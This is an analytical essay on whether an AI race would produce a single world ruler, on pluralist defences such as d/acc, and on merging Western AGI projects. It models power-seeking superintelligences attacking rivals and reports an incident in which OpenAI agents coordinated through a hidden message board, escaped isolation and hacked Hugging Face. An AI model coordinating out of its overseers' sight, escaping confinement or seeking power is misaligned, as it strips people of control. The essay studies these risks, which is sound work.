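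## Would the winner of an AI race end up ruling the others?

If AI began to improve itself fast enough, twenty developers could be close together one year and one of them could dominate the rest the next. The number of competitors in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how a race to superintelligence would end. *AGI and World Government* (2026) makes one of the clearest arguments that it could end with a single ruler. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the argument as unfinished work and claims only that this outcome is likely enough to take seriously.

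### From the first AGI to a world government

The argument assumes that the first project to build AGI aligns it successfully, so the AI does what its makers intend. The project must then decide whom the AI obeys when its written rules are unclear, and who may change those rules. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board, which would then control the AGI and the later systems that the project builds with it.

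The AGI then does AI research. If this causes a large enough intelligence explosion, the project soon has superintelligence while everyone else has far weaker AI. Forethought suggests that the project might then automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. It might also outmanoeuvre other governments so well that it never needs force. Forethought admits that this list is speculative.

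At that point the project decides what happens to the rest of the world. It could give power back by publishing its models or handing them to political leaders, but nobody could force it to. It would be a de facto world government, even if its board had only wanted to win a market or keep up with a foreign rival.

Forethought says the outcome depends on three features of the intelligence explosion: how fast capability grows (speed), how far it grows before it meets a limit (scale), and how much the project can do without outsiders such as chip suppliers (concentration). The argument also depends on some secrecy, though Forethought doesn't list it. The project gains a decisive strategic advantage "unless quickly checked by other actors", so it must either hide its progress or move faster than they can respond.

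Of the possible winners, a private company is the least likely to end up ruling the others. Its government has much more force, can monitor it, and can take it over when it becomes too powerful. So if a company won the race, its government would be more likely to end up as the ruler. A government project has nobody above it at home, but other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking parts until they got a copy of the model. A group of governments would be harder to stop, because it could include the whole chip supply chain and would have fewer enemies outside.

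### What a four-month lead is worth

Some people who want their country to race believe that even a small lead would be enough for it to end up ruling the others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls this the dominance doctrine. They argue that once AI systems do the research, the country with the best systems will improve them fastest, so its lead will keep growing and no rival will be able to catch up.

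Suppose the leader's capability, measured as the amount of research its AI can do, doubles every *d* months, and a rival follows the same path *L* months later. The leader is then always 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as the rival. The figures below are illustrative and assume the rival is four months behind.

| Time for capability to double | Leader's capability compared with the rival's |
|---|---|
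| **12 months** | 1.3 times |
| **4 months** | 2 times |
| **2 months** | 4 times |
| **1 month** | 16 times |
| **2 weeks** | about 256 times |

In both the first row and the last, the rival will have in four months what the leader has today. With a doubling time of a year, that lead gives the leader the equivalent of a slightly larger research staff, but with a doubling time of two weeks, it gives the leader the equivalent of 256 researchers for each of the rival's.

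The lag is therefore as important as the speed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on how countries could verify limits on AI, defines "catch-up time" as the number of months the leader could stop work and still be ahead. In its model, catch-up time depends on how quickly advances spread. If a theft cut the rival's lag from four months to two weeks, the leader's advantage in the table would shrink from sixteenfold to 1.4-fold.

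That paper's model also explicitly assumes that the dangerous period ends for both countries as soon as one reaches the final milestone. The table doesn't prove this either. Sixteen times as many researchers rarely make sixteen times as many discoveries, and discoveries still have to be turned into weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine numbered levels of capability and suggest that AI at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals only slightly behind. Even a leader with a large enough lead has to use it before the others respond.

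### Attack, defence and lag

*The Polarity Problem*, a draft by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, turns this into a simple model of competition between AI systems that seek power for themselves. Much of the reasoning would also apply to two states using AI against each other.

The model compares three lengths of time. Attack time, *A*, is how long the leading AI needs to plan and carry out an attack that would permanently disable its rival. Defence time, *D*, is how long the rival needs to protect itself. The lag, *L*, is how far the rival's development trails the leader's. The leader's attack is complete after *A*, and the rival is safe after *L* + *D*, so one superintelligence is left if *A* is less than *L* + *D*, and several if *A* is greater. How long an AI takes to become capable of attack or defence makes no difference, as long as it is the same for both.

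In one of their examples, an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50, and the rival is 51 days behind. The attack comes one day before the rival's defence is ready, so the leading AI wins. If both AIs had less computing power, and attack and defence each took 50% longer, the attack would take 150 days. The rival, still 51 days behind, would be ready after 126, so both would survive.

An intelligence explosion would reverse this example. It would speed up planning for attack and defence without shortening the existing lag, so the same lag would increasingly favour the leader. This effect would be weaker for attacks that depended on slow physical work, such as building thousands of drones.

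Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards expecting a single winner. The lag gives the leader an advantage even when attack and defence take equally long, and they argue that attack is probably quicker. In a cyberattack, the attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defender has missed. But they say defence may have the advantage when the defender can spend enough to find nearly all the flaws.

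The simple model assumes that there are only two AIs and that each knows which is ahead. It also assumes that the leader attacks as soon as it can, that any attack on an undefended rival succeeds, and that nobody bargains. When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein drop some of these assumptions, a single winner becomes less likely. An AI that doesn't know whether it is first has good reason to defend itself before attacking, because a hidden leader could destroy it while it was undefended.

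The leader must also beat every rival to rule alone. If it had an independent 80 per cent chance of beating each of five rivals, it would beat all five only 33 per cent of the time. I invented these figures to illustrate why having more rivals makes a single ruler less likely, even if the leader is stronger than any one of them.

### Why several might be safer

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer several superintelligences to one. In their example, each new superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. There is then a 90 per cent chance that a lone survivor won't share them, but if a hundred survive, about ten will. People might also keep some influence by joining a coalition of AIs, as small countries do in alliances.

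They accept that wars between superintelligences could kill bystanders. If such wars were likely to go on and on, they say, it might be safer to gamble once on a single AI. They also doubt that starting more AGI projects would be good on balance. They think it would shorten the lag but make it harder for everyone to agree not to build power-seeking systems at all.

The thought experiment depends on the ten friendly AIs being able to protect people. In the model, several AIs survive only when defence works, so the friendly ones probably survive too. But an AI that could not disable its rivals might still release a deadly virus, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say their model isn't well suited to conflicts between AI and humanity. The friendly AIs may not exist either. If developers all use similar training methods, every system could end up with the same flaw.

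### What could stop the leader

Leads in AI have been short so far, between countries as well as companies. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. An estimate from May 2026 put open models only four months behind the best closed ones. This is good evidence that rivals can keep the lag small. But people still did most of the research in those years, so we can't infer from them how much a four-month lead would matter if AI did the research.

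Rivals can also steal the leader's technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, of which only the highest would protect a company from a determined operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and they could hardly reach 4 or 5 within a few months. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that companies guard their algorithmic secrets poorly. Without stealing anything, a rival can train its own model on the answers of the leader's model, which is called distillation.

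Stealing the leader's model helps a thief less if the thief has few chips. If the leader had ten times as many, it could run about ten times as many copies of the same model. The stolen model would also become outdated quickly in an intelligence explosion, so the thief would need to keep stealing newer models or improve the stolen one without help.

Nuclear weapons may be the strongest obstacle to a world ruler. A government that could still destroy the leader's cities would be very hard to conquer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that some analysts worry AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such methods, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures.

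In a student dissertation, Wu (2022) notes that having the first atomic bombs did not give the United States control of the world. The comparison is loose, because America had few bombs at first and wasn't trying to conquer everybody. Wu's more useful point is that resisting domination usually takes less time than achieving it. In the model's terms, *D* would be much smaller than *A*, and several powers would survive if the lag were short.

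Nuclear weapons, however, would be little use against a rival that gained control through trade or persuasion. A state that expected its missiles to become useless might also fire them first in a crisis, and threats to sabotage a rival's data centres could have the same effect. So deterrence might prevent one state from ruling the others but increase the risk of war.

It's also possible that nobody would win, because a board that rushed through an intelligence explosion could easily lose control of its own AI. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working in isolation coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. These agents were far from superintelligent, but OpenAI still failed to control them.

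### How much AI speeds up AI research

The case for a single ruler therefore depends heavily on whether AI research will accelerate as much as Forethought supposes. The latest broad review is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

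Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. These are the company's own figures, and they measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster research becomes. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would be only about 35 per cent faster.

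Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a similar threshold, self-sustaining acceleration, which AI reaches when it can keep speeding up progress without any growth in human labour or computing power. Handing all the research to AI may not be enough, because progress will still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI workforce.

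Chan and colleagues express this balance as *r* = *λ*/*β*, where *λ* measures how much extra research effort adds to progress and *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Progress accelerates when *r* is greater than 1. A study of three areas of AI research gave central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9.

The averages in that study were 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*, a difference of 0.39. If AI did all the research, each doubling of software quality would take (1/2)^0.39, or about 76 per cent, of the time the previous one took. If the doubling time started at 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

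A modest lead could become decisive on that curve. For example, if two competitors followed it four months apart, the leader's software would be about 1.8 times as good when the second one started. Thirteen months later it would be about 17 times as good, although the lag would still be four months.

But the calculation is fragile. In two of the three research areas, the plausible range for *r* extends below 1. The estimates come from years when computing power was also growing fast, which may make software progress look more self-sustaining than it is. The curve also leaves out shortages of chips for experiments or of data for training. Chan and colleagues say the evidence on whether computing power would be a bottleneck is mixed.

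Training a large model can also take three months or more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) defines the generation time as the time from one AI to the improved AI it helps build. If each generation took three months, a rival four months behind would never be more than two generations behind, so the leader could dominate only if one or two generations made an enormous difference. Developers might shorten the generation time by improving models without retraining them from scratch, but Ord thinks it highly unlikely that this time could approach zero. He expects the fastest growth to end when the generation time can't get any shorter. He still thinks self-improvement would widen the gap to a rival a few months behind and make a winner-take-all result more likely.

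### The consequence for pluralism

The earlier comparison of disasters used an invented 3 per cent chance that a race ends in permanent dictatorship. One way to get that figure is to suppose a 40 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion, a 30 per cent chance that one project turns it into a decisive lead, a 50 per cent chance that people keep control of that project's AI, and a 50 per cent chance that those people then rule as permanent dictators. Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying them gives 3 per cent.

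Someone who thought each of the first two steps twice as likely would get 12 per cent, which is more than the 8 per cent chance of dictatorship assumed for a central controller. The controller also had the lower chance of catastrophe, so it would be safer in both respects. Someone who thought each of those steps half as likely would get less than 1 per cent, which would strengthen the case against the controller. The measurements of AI research don't rule out either view.

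Critics of central control therefore can't defend pluralism just by leaving competition alone. If the race produces a ruler, independent powers would disappear just as they would under a deliberately created controller, and nobody would have agreed on limits beforehand. Critics who think this unlikely have to explain what would stop the leader, and the existence of many companies is not enough to explain it.

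Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest ways to keep several powers in the race. Developers could use AI to find and repair flaws in their systems before anyone attacked, which would shorten *D*. Limiting the computing power available to every AGI project would lengthen *A*, but somebody would need the authority to impose the limit. Publishing the best models would shorten *L* without requiring that authority, but would also give them to anyone who wanted to misuse them.

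## Can a world with many AI powers be kept safe?

In a world with many AI powers, one power might overrun the rest, or someone among them might use AI to do something terrible. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes to address both dangers by making protection easier than attack.

Buterin (2023) argued in *My techno-optimism* that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed. Some inventions reliably make people safer, and some reduce the harm that others do. He thinks the pursuit of profit will produce too few of these, so people have to choose them deliberately. According to 80,000 Hours, the essay won praise from both people who want to speed AI up and people who want to slow it down.

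Buterin calls the plan d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) restates the aim as speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves ahead of those that help them do harm. He also wants these technologies to spread power instead of giving it to an elite that decides right and wrong for everyone. A medieval castle would not meet this second aim, because the people it protected had to obey its lord. His models are democratic Switzerland and Zomia, the highlands of South-East Asia whose peoples long lived beyond the reach of any state.

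Bostrom proposed dealing with easily made weapons by monitoring people and intercepting anyone who was making one. D/acc would instead make the weapons less effective, so that this monitoring isn't needed.

Buterin also asked his followers online whether they would rather see a technology that was too dangerous to release to everyone given to a monopolist or delayed by ten years. On three platforms, and with three different monopolists, they voted overwhelmingly for delay. This surprised him, because he thinks even a decade's delay is enormously harmful. His followers aren't typical of the public, and he didn't mention that somebody would have to enforce the delay. But delay is a third option, besides a race and a single controller.

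### Defences in biology, software and information

In biology, Buterin points to progress on open-source vaccines and growing interest in indoor air quality. Clean air is a defence that can work without anyone in charge of it. An airborne virus keeps spreading only while each infected person infects more than one other on average. Suppose each infects three others, and filters or germ-killing lamps prevent 80 per cent of infections in the buildings that have them. The outbreak dies out if more than about 83 per cent of infections would otherwise occur in those buildings. If only half would, each person still infects 1.8 others and the virus keeps spreading.

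Equipment that cleans indoor air ends an outbreak if *ce* is greater than 1 − 1/*R*, where *c* is the share of infections that would happen in protected buildings, *e* is the share of those that the equipment prevents, and *R* is the number of people each person infects without it. If *R* were 9, equipment that prevented 80 per cent of infections would not be enough even if it were in every building, and people would need vaccines as well. But the equipment works equally well whether the virus came from an animal, a laboratory accident or a terrorist who used AI.

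Buterin promotes AI-assisted formal verification of software, in which AI helps produce a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. A proof covers every possible input, while ordinary testing tries only some of them. But the specification can still be wrong, and a proof doesn't protect a hospital running old code that nobody has checked. iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad global* reports that he is betting about 90 per cent of his wealth on AI not destroying the security of cryptocurrencies, since the tools that automate attacks can also find and fix vulnerabilities. He probably held much of that wealth in cryptocurrency already, so the bet is weaker evidence of his confidence than it seems.

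His examples for information include Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts. X shows a correction to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. He also mentions prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price gives a rough probability, and cryptographic identity checks that let people prove one fact about themselves, such as their citizenship, without revealing anything else. Community Notes could come to need these checks, because AI could otherwise run thousands of fake accounts that pretend to disagree.

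Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and the economist Glen Weyl apply a similar idea to politics in *Plurality* (2024). They want technology to help people cooperate across their differences without making them alike. In 2015 Taiwan used a tool called Polis to discuss how to regulate Uber. Participants voted on one another's statements but couldn't reply to them, and the software identified those that opposing groups both supported. This is encouraging evidence that a society can work out rules for a technology without a ruler deciding them. But the government still had to turn the result into law, and regulating taxis is much easier than stopping a race to superintelligence.

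### Spreading the sources of power

Good defences might not stop one company from peacefully becoming too powerful. Buterin's December 2025 essay *Balance of power* therefore proposed spreading the sources of power through open standards, the diffusion of technology and interoperability, which lets competing products work together. If people could move their whole history from one AI assistant to another in a minute, no company could keep them by making it hard to leave. Companies would also find it harder to turn a lead in users into a lasting lead in data.

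These measures need a government strong enough to impose them on the largest companies. They also do little about the parts of the supply chain with the fewest suppliers, since an open standard for the machines that print advanced chips won't help much if only one company knows how to build them.

In his 2026 Windows on Theory essay *All Watched Over*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, compares today's AI systems to the big IBM computers of the 1960s, which many on the left saw as part of the military-industrial complex. Californian hobbyists wanted small, cheap machines instead, and their movement led to the personal computer. Barak doesn't expect a similar shift to happen by itself, because more computing power makes AI more capable and the data centres keep growing. He fears that concentrated power may be the "default path".

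He argues that people can still choose otherwise. "No party should have a monopoly on intelligence," he writes, and he applies this even to well-behaved AI. He credits the success of the United States to its checks and balances, since not all of its presidents were saints or geniuses. He also doubts that centralized means can produce a decentralized future. That doubt counts against a controller who promises to hand back power later and, to a lesser degree, against a government that forces companies to share.

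### Resilience or restricted access

A government that fears misuse of AI can limit who has it, or prepare society to cope when some people misuse it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer the second approach, which they call resilience. They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. They think limits on access would be hard to enforce and would leave everyone relying on a few companies, so one failure could do damage everywhere.

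One proposal is to put defences where the harm happens. A model asked to write a persuasive email often can't tell whether the sender is a legitimate business or a scammer, but a mail service can see that the same message went to 50,000 strangers with a link to a fake bank website. The argument is strong in the case of fraud, but it assumes that society can absorb the harm and that change is slow enough for people to adapt. An intelligence explosion would leave too little time for that.

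Buterin has similar doubts about controlling the models. In 2021 he gave a large holding of the Shiba Inu cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks and sold the holding for about $500 million. He later objected to the institute's political campaigning on AI, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety*. He wrote that such campaigns can "solve problems in a way that is both authoritarian and fragile", even if nobody intends it. He thinks users can easily get round the safeguards in models trained to refuse dangerous requests, and that governments may then ban open-source systems or let one approved company take over. He has instead put about $40 million into secure hardware and related research.

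Barak notes that there were real Soviet spies in the United States during the McCarthy period, and that the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden exposed its surveillance, but he thinks the loss of freedom wasn't worth it in either case. The comparison with AI works well for most misuse but is weaker for biological weapons, because neither the spies nor the terrorists could have killed millions of people from a rented laboratory.

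### If a few people could kill millions

If AI gave a small group the means to kill millions, every additional holder of that AI would be another chance for disaster.

Suppose a million people have a model that could help them make a weapon of mass destruction, and one in a million tries each year. If defences stop 90 per cent of attempts, one succeeds every ten years on average. If 100 million people have the model, there are 100 attempts a year, and ten succeed against the same defences. To get back to one success every ten years, the defences would have to stop 99.9 per cent of attempts.

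The expected number of successful attacks per year is *N* × *q* × *s*, where *N* is the number of holders, *q* is the share of them who attempt an attack each year, and *s* is the chance that an attempt gets past the defences. Wider access raises *N*. For pluralism to be safe, *s* must therefore fall at least as fast as *N* grows, and any attack that still succeeds must be small enough for society to recover from. This standard is stricter than requiring attacks to cost more than defence on average, because defenders who stop 99 attacks out of 100 may still lose everything to the one that succeeds.

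Wider access can also improve the defences. Thousands of hospitals, universities and programmers with good AI will find more flaws and develop more treatments than one agency could, and a mistake at one of them needn't spread to the others. Safety therefore depends on whether defensive capabilities spread as easily as offensive ones.

Defenses are easier to distribute in software than in biology. A programmer who repairs a flaw can send the repair to every computer in the world at almost no cost, although the owners still have to install it. In biology, the attack spreads more easily than the defense, because a virus copies itself while people have to manufacture vaccines, deliver them and fit air filters one building at a time.

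### What the tests have found

Recent cyber evaluations suggest that defenders have some advantage over attackers. In July 2026 the British and American government institutes that test AI published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to iProUP, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of offensive hacking, while the leading closed American models averaged 76.2 per cent. Anyone can download Kimi K3, but far fewer people can use the stronger American models without restrictions, so defenders who have that access can look for flaws before most attackers can.

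But Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, the most capable open model until that June, so the tools available to everybody are improving. The May 2026 estimate suggested that open models are about four months behind, which is enough time to repair a widely used web browser but not to replace the software in every power station. A test score also doesn't measure how well real systems resist attack. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, even though the company specializes in AI.

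There is less direct evidence for biology. Since 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic have put extra safeguards on some of their models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help a beginner make a biological weapon. Testing whether a model can answer questions about viruses is easy, but testing whether it helps an untrained person grow one takes a controlled trial lasting weeks or months. By the time the results appear, the companies are selling better models, so a reassuring result may be out of date. An alarming score on the questions may also exaggerate what people can do in a laboratory.

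### Limiting uses or limiting users

In October 2026 Buterin backed Moonshot's decision to leave high-level offensive hacking skills out of the training data for its Kimi 3.1 model. He wrote that discriminating between uses of a model is much less serious than discriminating between its users. iProUP quotes his fear of a society where people are second-, third- or fourth-class citizens in their access to AI, depending on their credentials and nationality.

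This is consistent with his complaint about models that refuse. A model trained to refuse still has the dangerous knowledge, and a clever user may get it out, while a model that never learned it has much less to extract. But anyone who downloads a model can train it further, so a determined group with the right data could teach it some of what was left out.

Leaving offensive skills out of open models also hurts defenders. People find flaws in their own software by attacking it, so a small firm that can afford only an open model gets less help protecting itself and has to ask a large AI company for the rest. The firm then becomes one of the second-class users Buterin worries about. The tradeoff may be better in biology, because designing a vaccine probably doesn't require detailed knowledge of how to make a virus spread more easily, though the two kinds of knowledge overlap.

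One developer cannot keep a dangerous skill out of all open-weight models. If five open-weight developers each had an independent 90 per cent chance of leaving the skill out of their next model, the chance that all five did so would be only 59 per cent. The developers would also be in a multipolar trap, because each could attract users by leaving the skill in. A penalty for leaving it in would help, but whoever set the penalty would need authority over developers in at least the United States and China.

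### Why dispersed power needs rules

Some activists would go further than Buterin and replace the large AI companies with small, specialized models owned by communities. In Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, Alex Chalmers argues that this plan leaves out questions any government has to answer, such as who decides membership, pays for the computers, sets common standards and settles disputes between communities. He says the people who turn up to community meetings are usually activists, academics and professionals. He adds that small models might never produce public goods like AlphaFold, a large AI model that predicts the shapes of proteins.

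Chalmers prefers the tradition of James Madison and Alexis de Tocqueville, in which no single authority has complete power over any part of life. Tocqueville admired America's many overlapping associations because people could appeal from one to another. Chalmers also draws on Elinor Ostrom's studies of shared resources, and would let professional bodies, universities and open-source communities govern AI in the fields they understand. Doctors, for example, learn what an AI tool gets wrong by using it, and their licensing body could refuse to certify practices that rely on unsafe ones. An AI company would then have to satisfy many authorities, so capturing one regulator wouldn't be enough.

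A reader of the essay objected that taxi drivers asked to judge self-driving cars might call them unsafe to save their jobs. This is a real weakness, since the people Ostrom studied lived off the resource they were protecting. It's also a reason to have several authorities, so that one authority's refusal isn't final.

Chalmers concedes that none of this can stop a few companies from being the ones that make the most powerful models. He also says that securing those models against theft and setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities require government coordination, national or international. So although he opposes central control, he accepts a public authority for the kind of danger the misuse objection raises. He wants its powers limited to a few matters and everything else left to bodies closer to the users.

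### Can anyone choose the direction?

D/acc assumes that people can steer technology. Buterin debated this with Guillaume Verdon, founder of the company Extropic and, under the online name Beff Jezos, a leading advocate of effective accelerationism (e/acc). The venture capital firm a16z published the debate on its cryptocurrency podcast on 25 March 2026 (a16z crypto, *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, 2026) and again in April (a16z, *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*, 2026). The setting was not neutral, because a16z invests in technology companies and its chief technology officer for cryptocurrency was a host.

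According to *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, Verdon argues that broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than any regulation can concentrate it. Slowing down to build safeguards could let less scrupulous people pull ahead. The rapid spread of good models since 2023 supports him, but the chip supply chain doesn't, because it is still in a few hands after years of very fast progress. His side uses the same fact against Buterin, pointing out that no blockchain voting scheme changes who owns the hardware. They add that such votes can take weeks and that rich companies could buy enough tokens to win them.

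Coinlive reports Buterin as saying that reaching AGI in eight years would be safer than in four, and that a four-year delay is worthwhile but a four-hundred-year delay is unacceptable. He also doubted whether humanity can choose the eight-year path. This doubt weakens the case for d/acc only somewhat, because people can pay for vaccines and secure chips without a worldwide agreement, though they would have less time to finish if AGI arrives sooner.

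Suppose fitting clean-air equipment in most public buildings takes six years. If AI that makes dangerous viruses easy to design arrives in four years, people are exposed for two years. If it arrives in eight, the equipment is in place two years before then. AI might speed up the design of the equipment, but builders would still have to install it.

On 8 November 2026 Buterin argued that "a slowdown in compute hyper-scaling seems quite net good". According to Frances (2026) in *Crypto Bubble Check*, he reasoned that better algorithms will let today's data centres do within four years what bigger ones could do in two. The world could use the extra time to strengthen its defences against cyberattacks and biological risks, and a one-year slowdown in AI would delay science by much less than a year, since many other things hold research back.

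Local votes could slow AI development without a central controller. Five days earlier, voters in ten American states had decided 41 local measures on data centres, 28 of which would limit building if approved. But a company refused by one county can build in the next one or abroad, so local votes mainly make growth more expensive rather than stopping it, and rivals elsewhere may not slow down at all.

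### Where wide access is safe

The strength of the case for pluralism depends on what the AI can do. The table applies the two conditions, that defence keeps up with the number of attempted attacks and that society can recover from those that succeed.

| Capability | Can defence keep up? | Is wide access reasonable? |
|---|---|---|
| **Writing, advice, ordinary programming and research** | Mostly, through existing laws and institutions | Yes |
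| **Persuasion and large-scale fakery** | Perhaps, with better tools for checking claims and identities | Probably, while people can still correct mistakes |
| **Finding and exploiting software flaws** | Yes, if owners install repairs in time | After defenders have had a head start |
| **Designing viruses that spread between people** | Not yet, because protection is slow to build | No, until that protection is in place |
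| **Improving itself without human help** | Unknown | Not on present evidence |

Giving software defenders a head start means someone must decide who counts as a defender, and whoever decides gains power. Several bodies could share that decision, and the head start should be temporary, because a permanent one would create the classes of user that Buterin fears. Limits on what any publicly available model learns about biological viruses seem justified, and would affect almost no other uses of AI. But the limits have to cover every open model, because a model cannot be recalled once it is released.

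Self-improving AI is the hardest case for pluralists. Several powers may keep one another from ruling if they can align their systems and none is far ahead. If they can't align them, each additional project adds another chance of disaster. Clean air and verified software would block some of the ways a misaligned system could attack people, but nobody knows how many others it would find.

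## Should a country merge its AI developers into one project?

If every extra project that builds self-improving AI adds another chance of disaster, a government could lower the risk by merging its country's projects into one. Supporters often call this a Manhattan Project for AI, after the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*).

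A state could merge AI developers into one project without buying the companies. Under the Defense Production Act, a US president can compel firms to accept defence contracts and can allocate scarce supplies. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a president could use the Act to reserve so many chips for one project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers dispute whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts.

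### The case for a single project

The best-known case for a single project comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had fired. In "The Project", chapter IV of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily and to work with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He called this more a forecast than a recommendation, but he also argued that it was the only sane option.

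His first reason is that a government could better protect the models from theft. A lead over China is useless if China can copy the model, and he doubts that any private company could keep out a determined intelligence service. A government could vet and monitor the researchers, move them to a secure site and guard the data centres.

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) reached a similar conclusion after a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists. They say all the leading American laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning the Chinese Communist Party has access to them. US agencies aren't allowed to spy on American companies, so Beijing may know more than Washington about what OpenAI is doing. But many of their sources are anonymous and parts of the public version are blacked out, so outsiders can't check the strongest claims.

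Aschenbrenner also worries that the head of a private company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He argues that Americans trust one chain of command to control nuclear weapons, with courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders, rather than letting many companies own some.

A merged project could also be more careful than rival companies, which might all hurry through an intelligence explosion. It could delay a training run by three months if safety tests gave ambiguous results, and it could pool the West's chips and scientists to stay ahead of China. Aschenbrenner expects private firms to develop civilian uses later, much as Boeing used its experience with military bombers to build the 707 airliner. He admits he isn't confident that a government project would be competent.

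### Less racing at home, perhaps more abroad

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who later co-wrote the study of AI-enabled coups, weighed these arguments in a Forethought research note, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025). They define centralization strictly, as one project doing all the pre-training. The table lists the effects they expect.

| What merging affects | Expected direction | Main uncertainty |
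|---|---|---|
| **Racing between Western developers** | Less | How much regulation could have reduced it anyway |
| **Racing with China** | Unclear | How strongly China would respond |
| **Theft of models** | Unclear | Whether better protection would outweigh stronger attacks |
| **Concentration of power** | More | Whether limits on the project would hold |

With no domestic rival, a merged project would have less reason to rush, though teams inside it might still compete. Merging would help less if regulators could have slowed the separate companies. Competition also has some benefits. Companies examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and may sell safer products if customers can tell the difference.

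One reader doubted this last point because he had seen little sign that customers cared when OpenAI's safety team disappeared. He later noted that people, himself included, had switched to more capable models that lied to them. Davidson agreed that this counted slightly against his view, and other conversations had made him more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

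The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling chips would speed up American work, but a merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. China might merge its own developers in response, or try to slow the Americans by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the United States is four months ahead of China. Pooling chips brings American AGI forward by six months, bureaucracy delays it by two, and China responds by bringing its own AGI forward by five. American AGI then arrives four months earlier than it would have, and the lead shrinks to three months (4 + 6 − 2 − 5). The country would have less time to prepare and a shorter lead to use for safety. If China could gain only one month, the lead would grow to seven. The result depends on a Chinese decision that Washington does not control.

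Harris and Harris expect China to accelerate its own projects and sabotage a merged American one, because nobody could hide a data centre of the necessary size. But they also doubt that China could push much harder than it already does. If it can't, merging would provoke China less than Hadshar and Davidson fear.

Even a longer lead helps safety only if the leader slows down. Hadshar and Davidson point out that a government that merged its companies to beat China would find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment. So the two main reasons for merging, caution and speed, can conflict. A slow, bureaucratic project would disappoint people who want to win the race, but it might suit people who fear the race, as long as China didn't overtake the project.

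### One target or several

A single project is easier to guard than several, but it is also a more valuable target. In one reader's example, a spy agency has a 50 per cent chance of breaking into a merged project. If it divided its effort among three companies, its chance of breaking into each one might fall to 33 per cent, but it would still have a 70 per cent chance of getting into at least one. For the three companies to be as safe as the merged project, the chance for each would have to fall to about 21 per cent.

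This assumes that a theft from any of the three companies would be equally harmful. If one company were far behind the others, stealing its model would do less harm, but that company would also be a weaker check on the leaders.

Instead of merging the companies, the government could protect several of them itself, or require them all to meet a high security standard at their own expense. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why this couldn't work, though they say they aren't security experts. They add that a very large project might have more staff and buildings to infiltrate than the separate companies had. They think merging is more likely to keep models away from criminals and weaker states than from China, which would have the skill and a stronger motive to try again.

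### Why the critics worry most about power

Merging the developers would concentrate power in three ways. It would remove the rivals with enough expertise to expose wrongdoing. Without competitors, the merged project would have less reason to sell good AI widely and cheaply. It would also have stronger ties to the government, because a president can supervise one project far more closely than five. These changes would make the AI-enabled coups described earlier easier to carry out.

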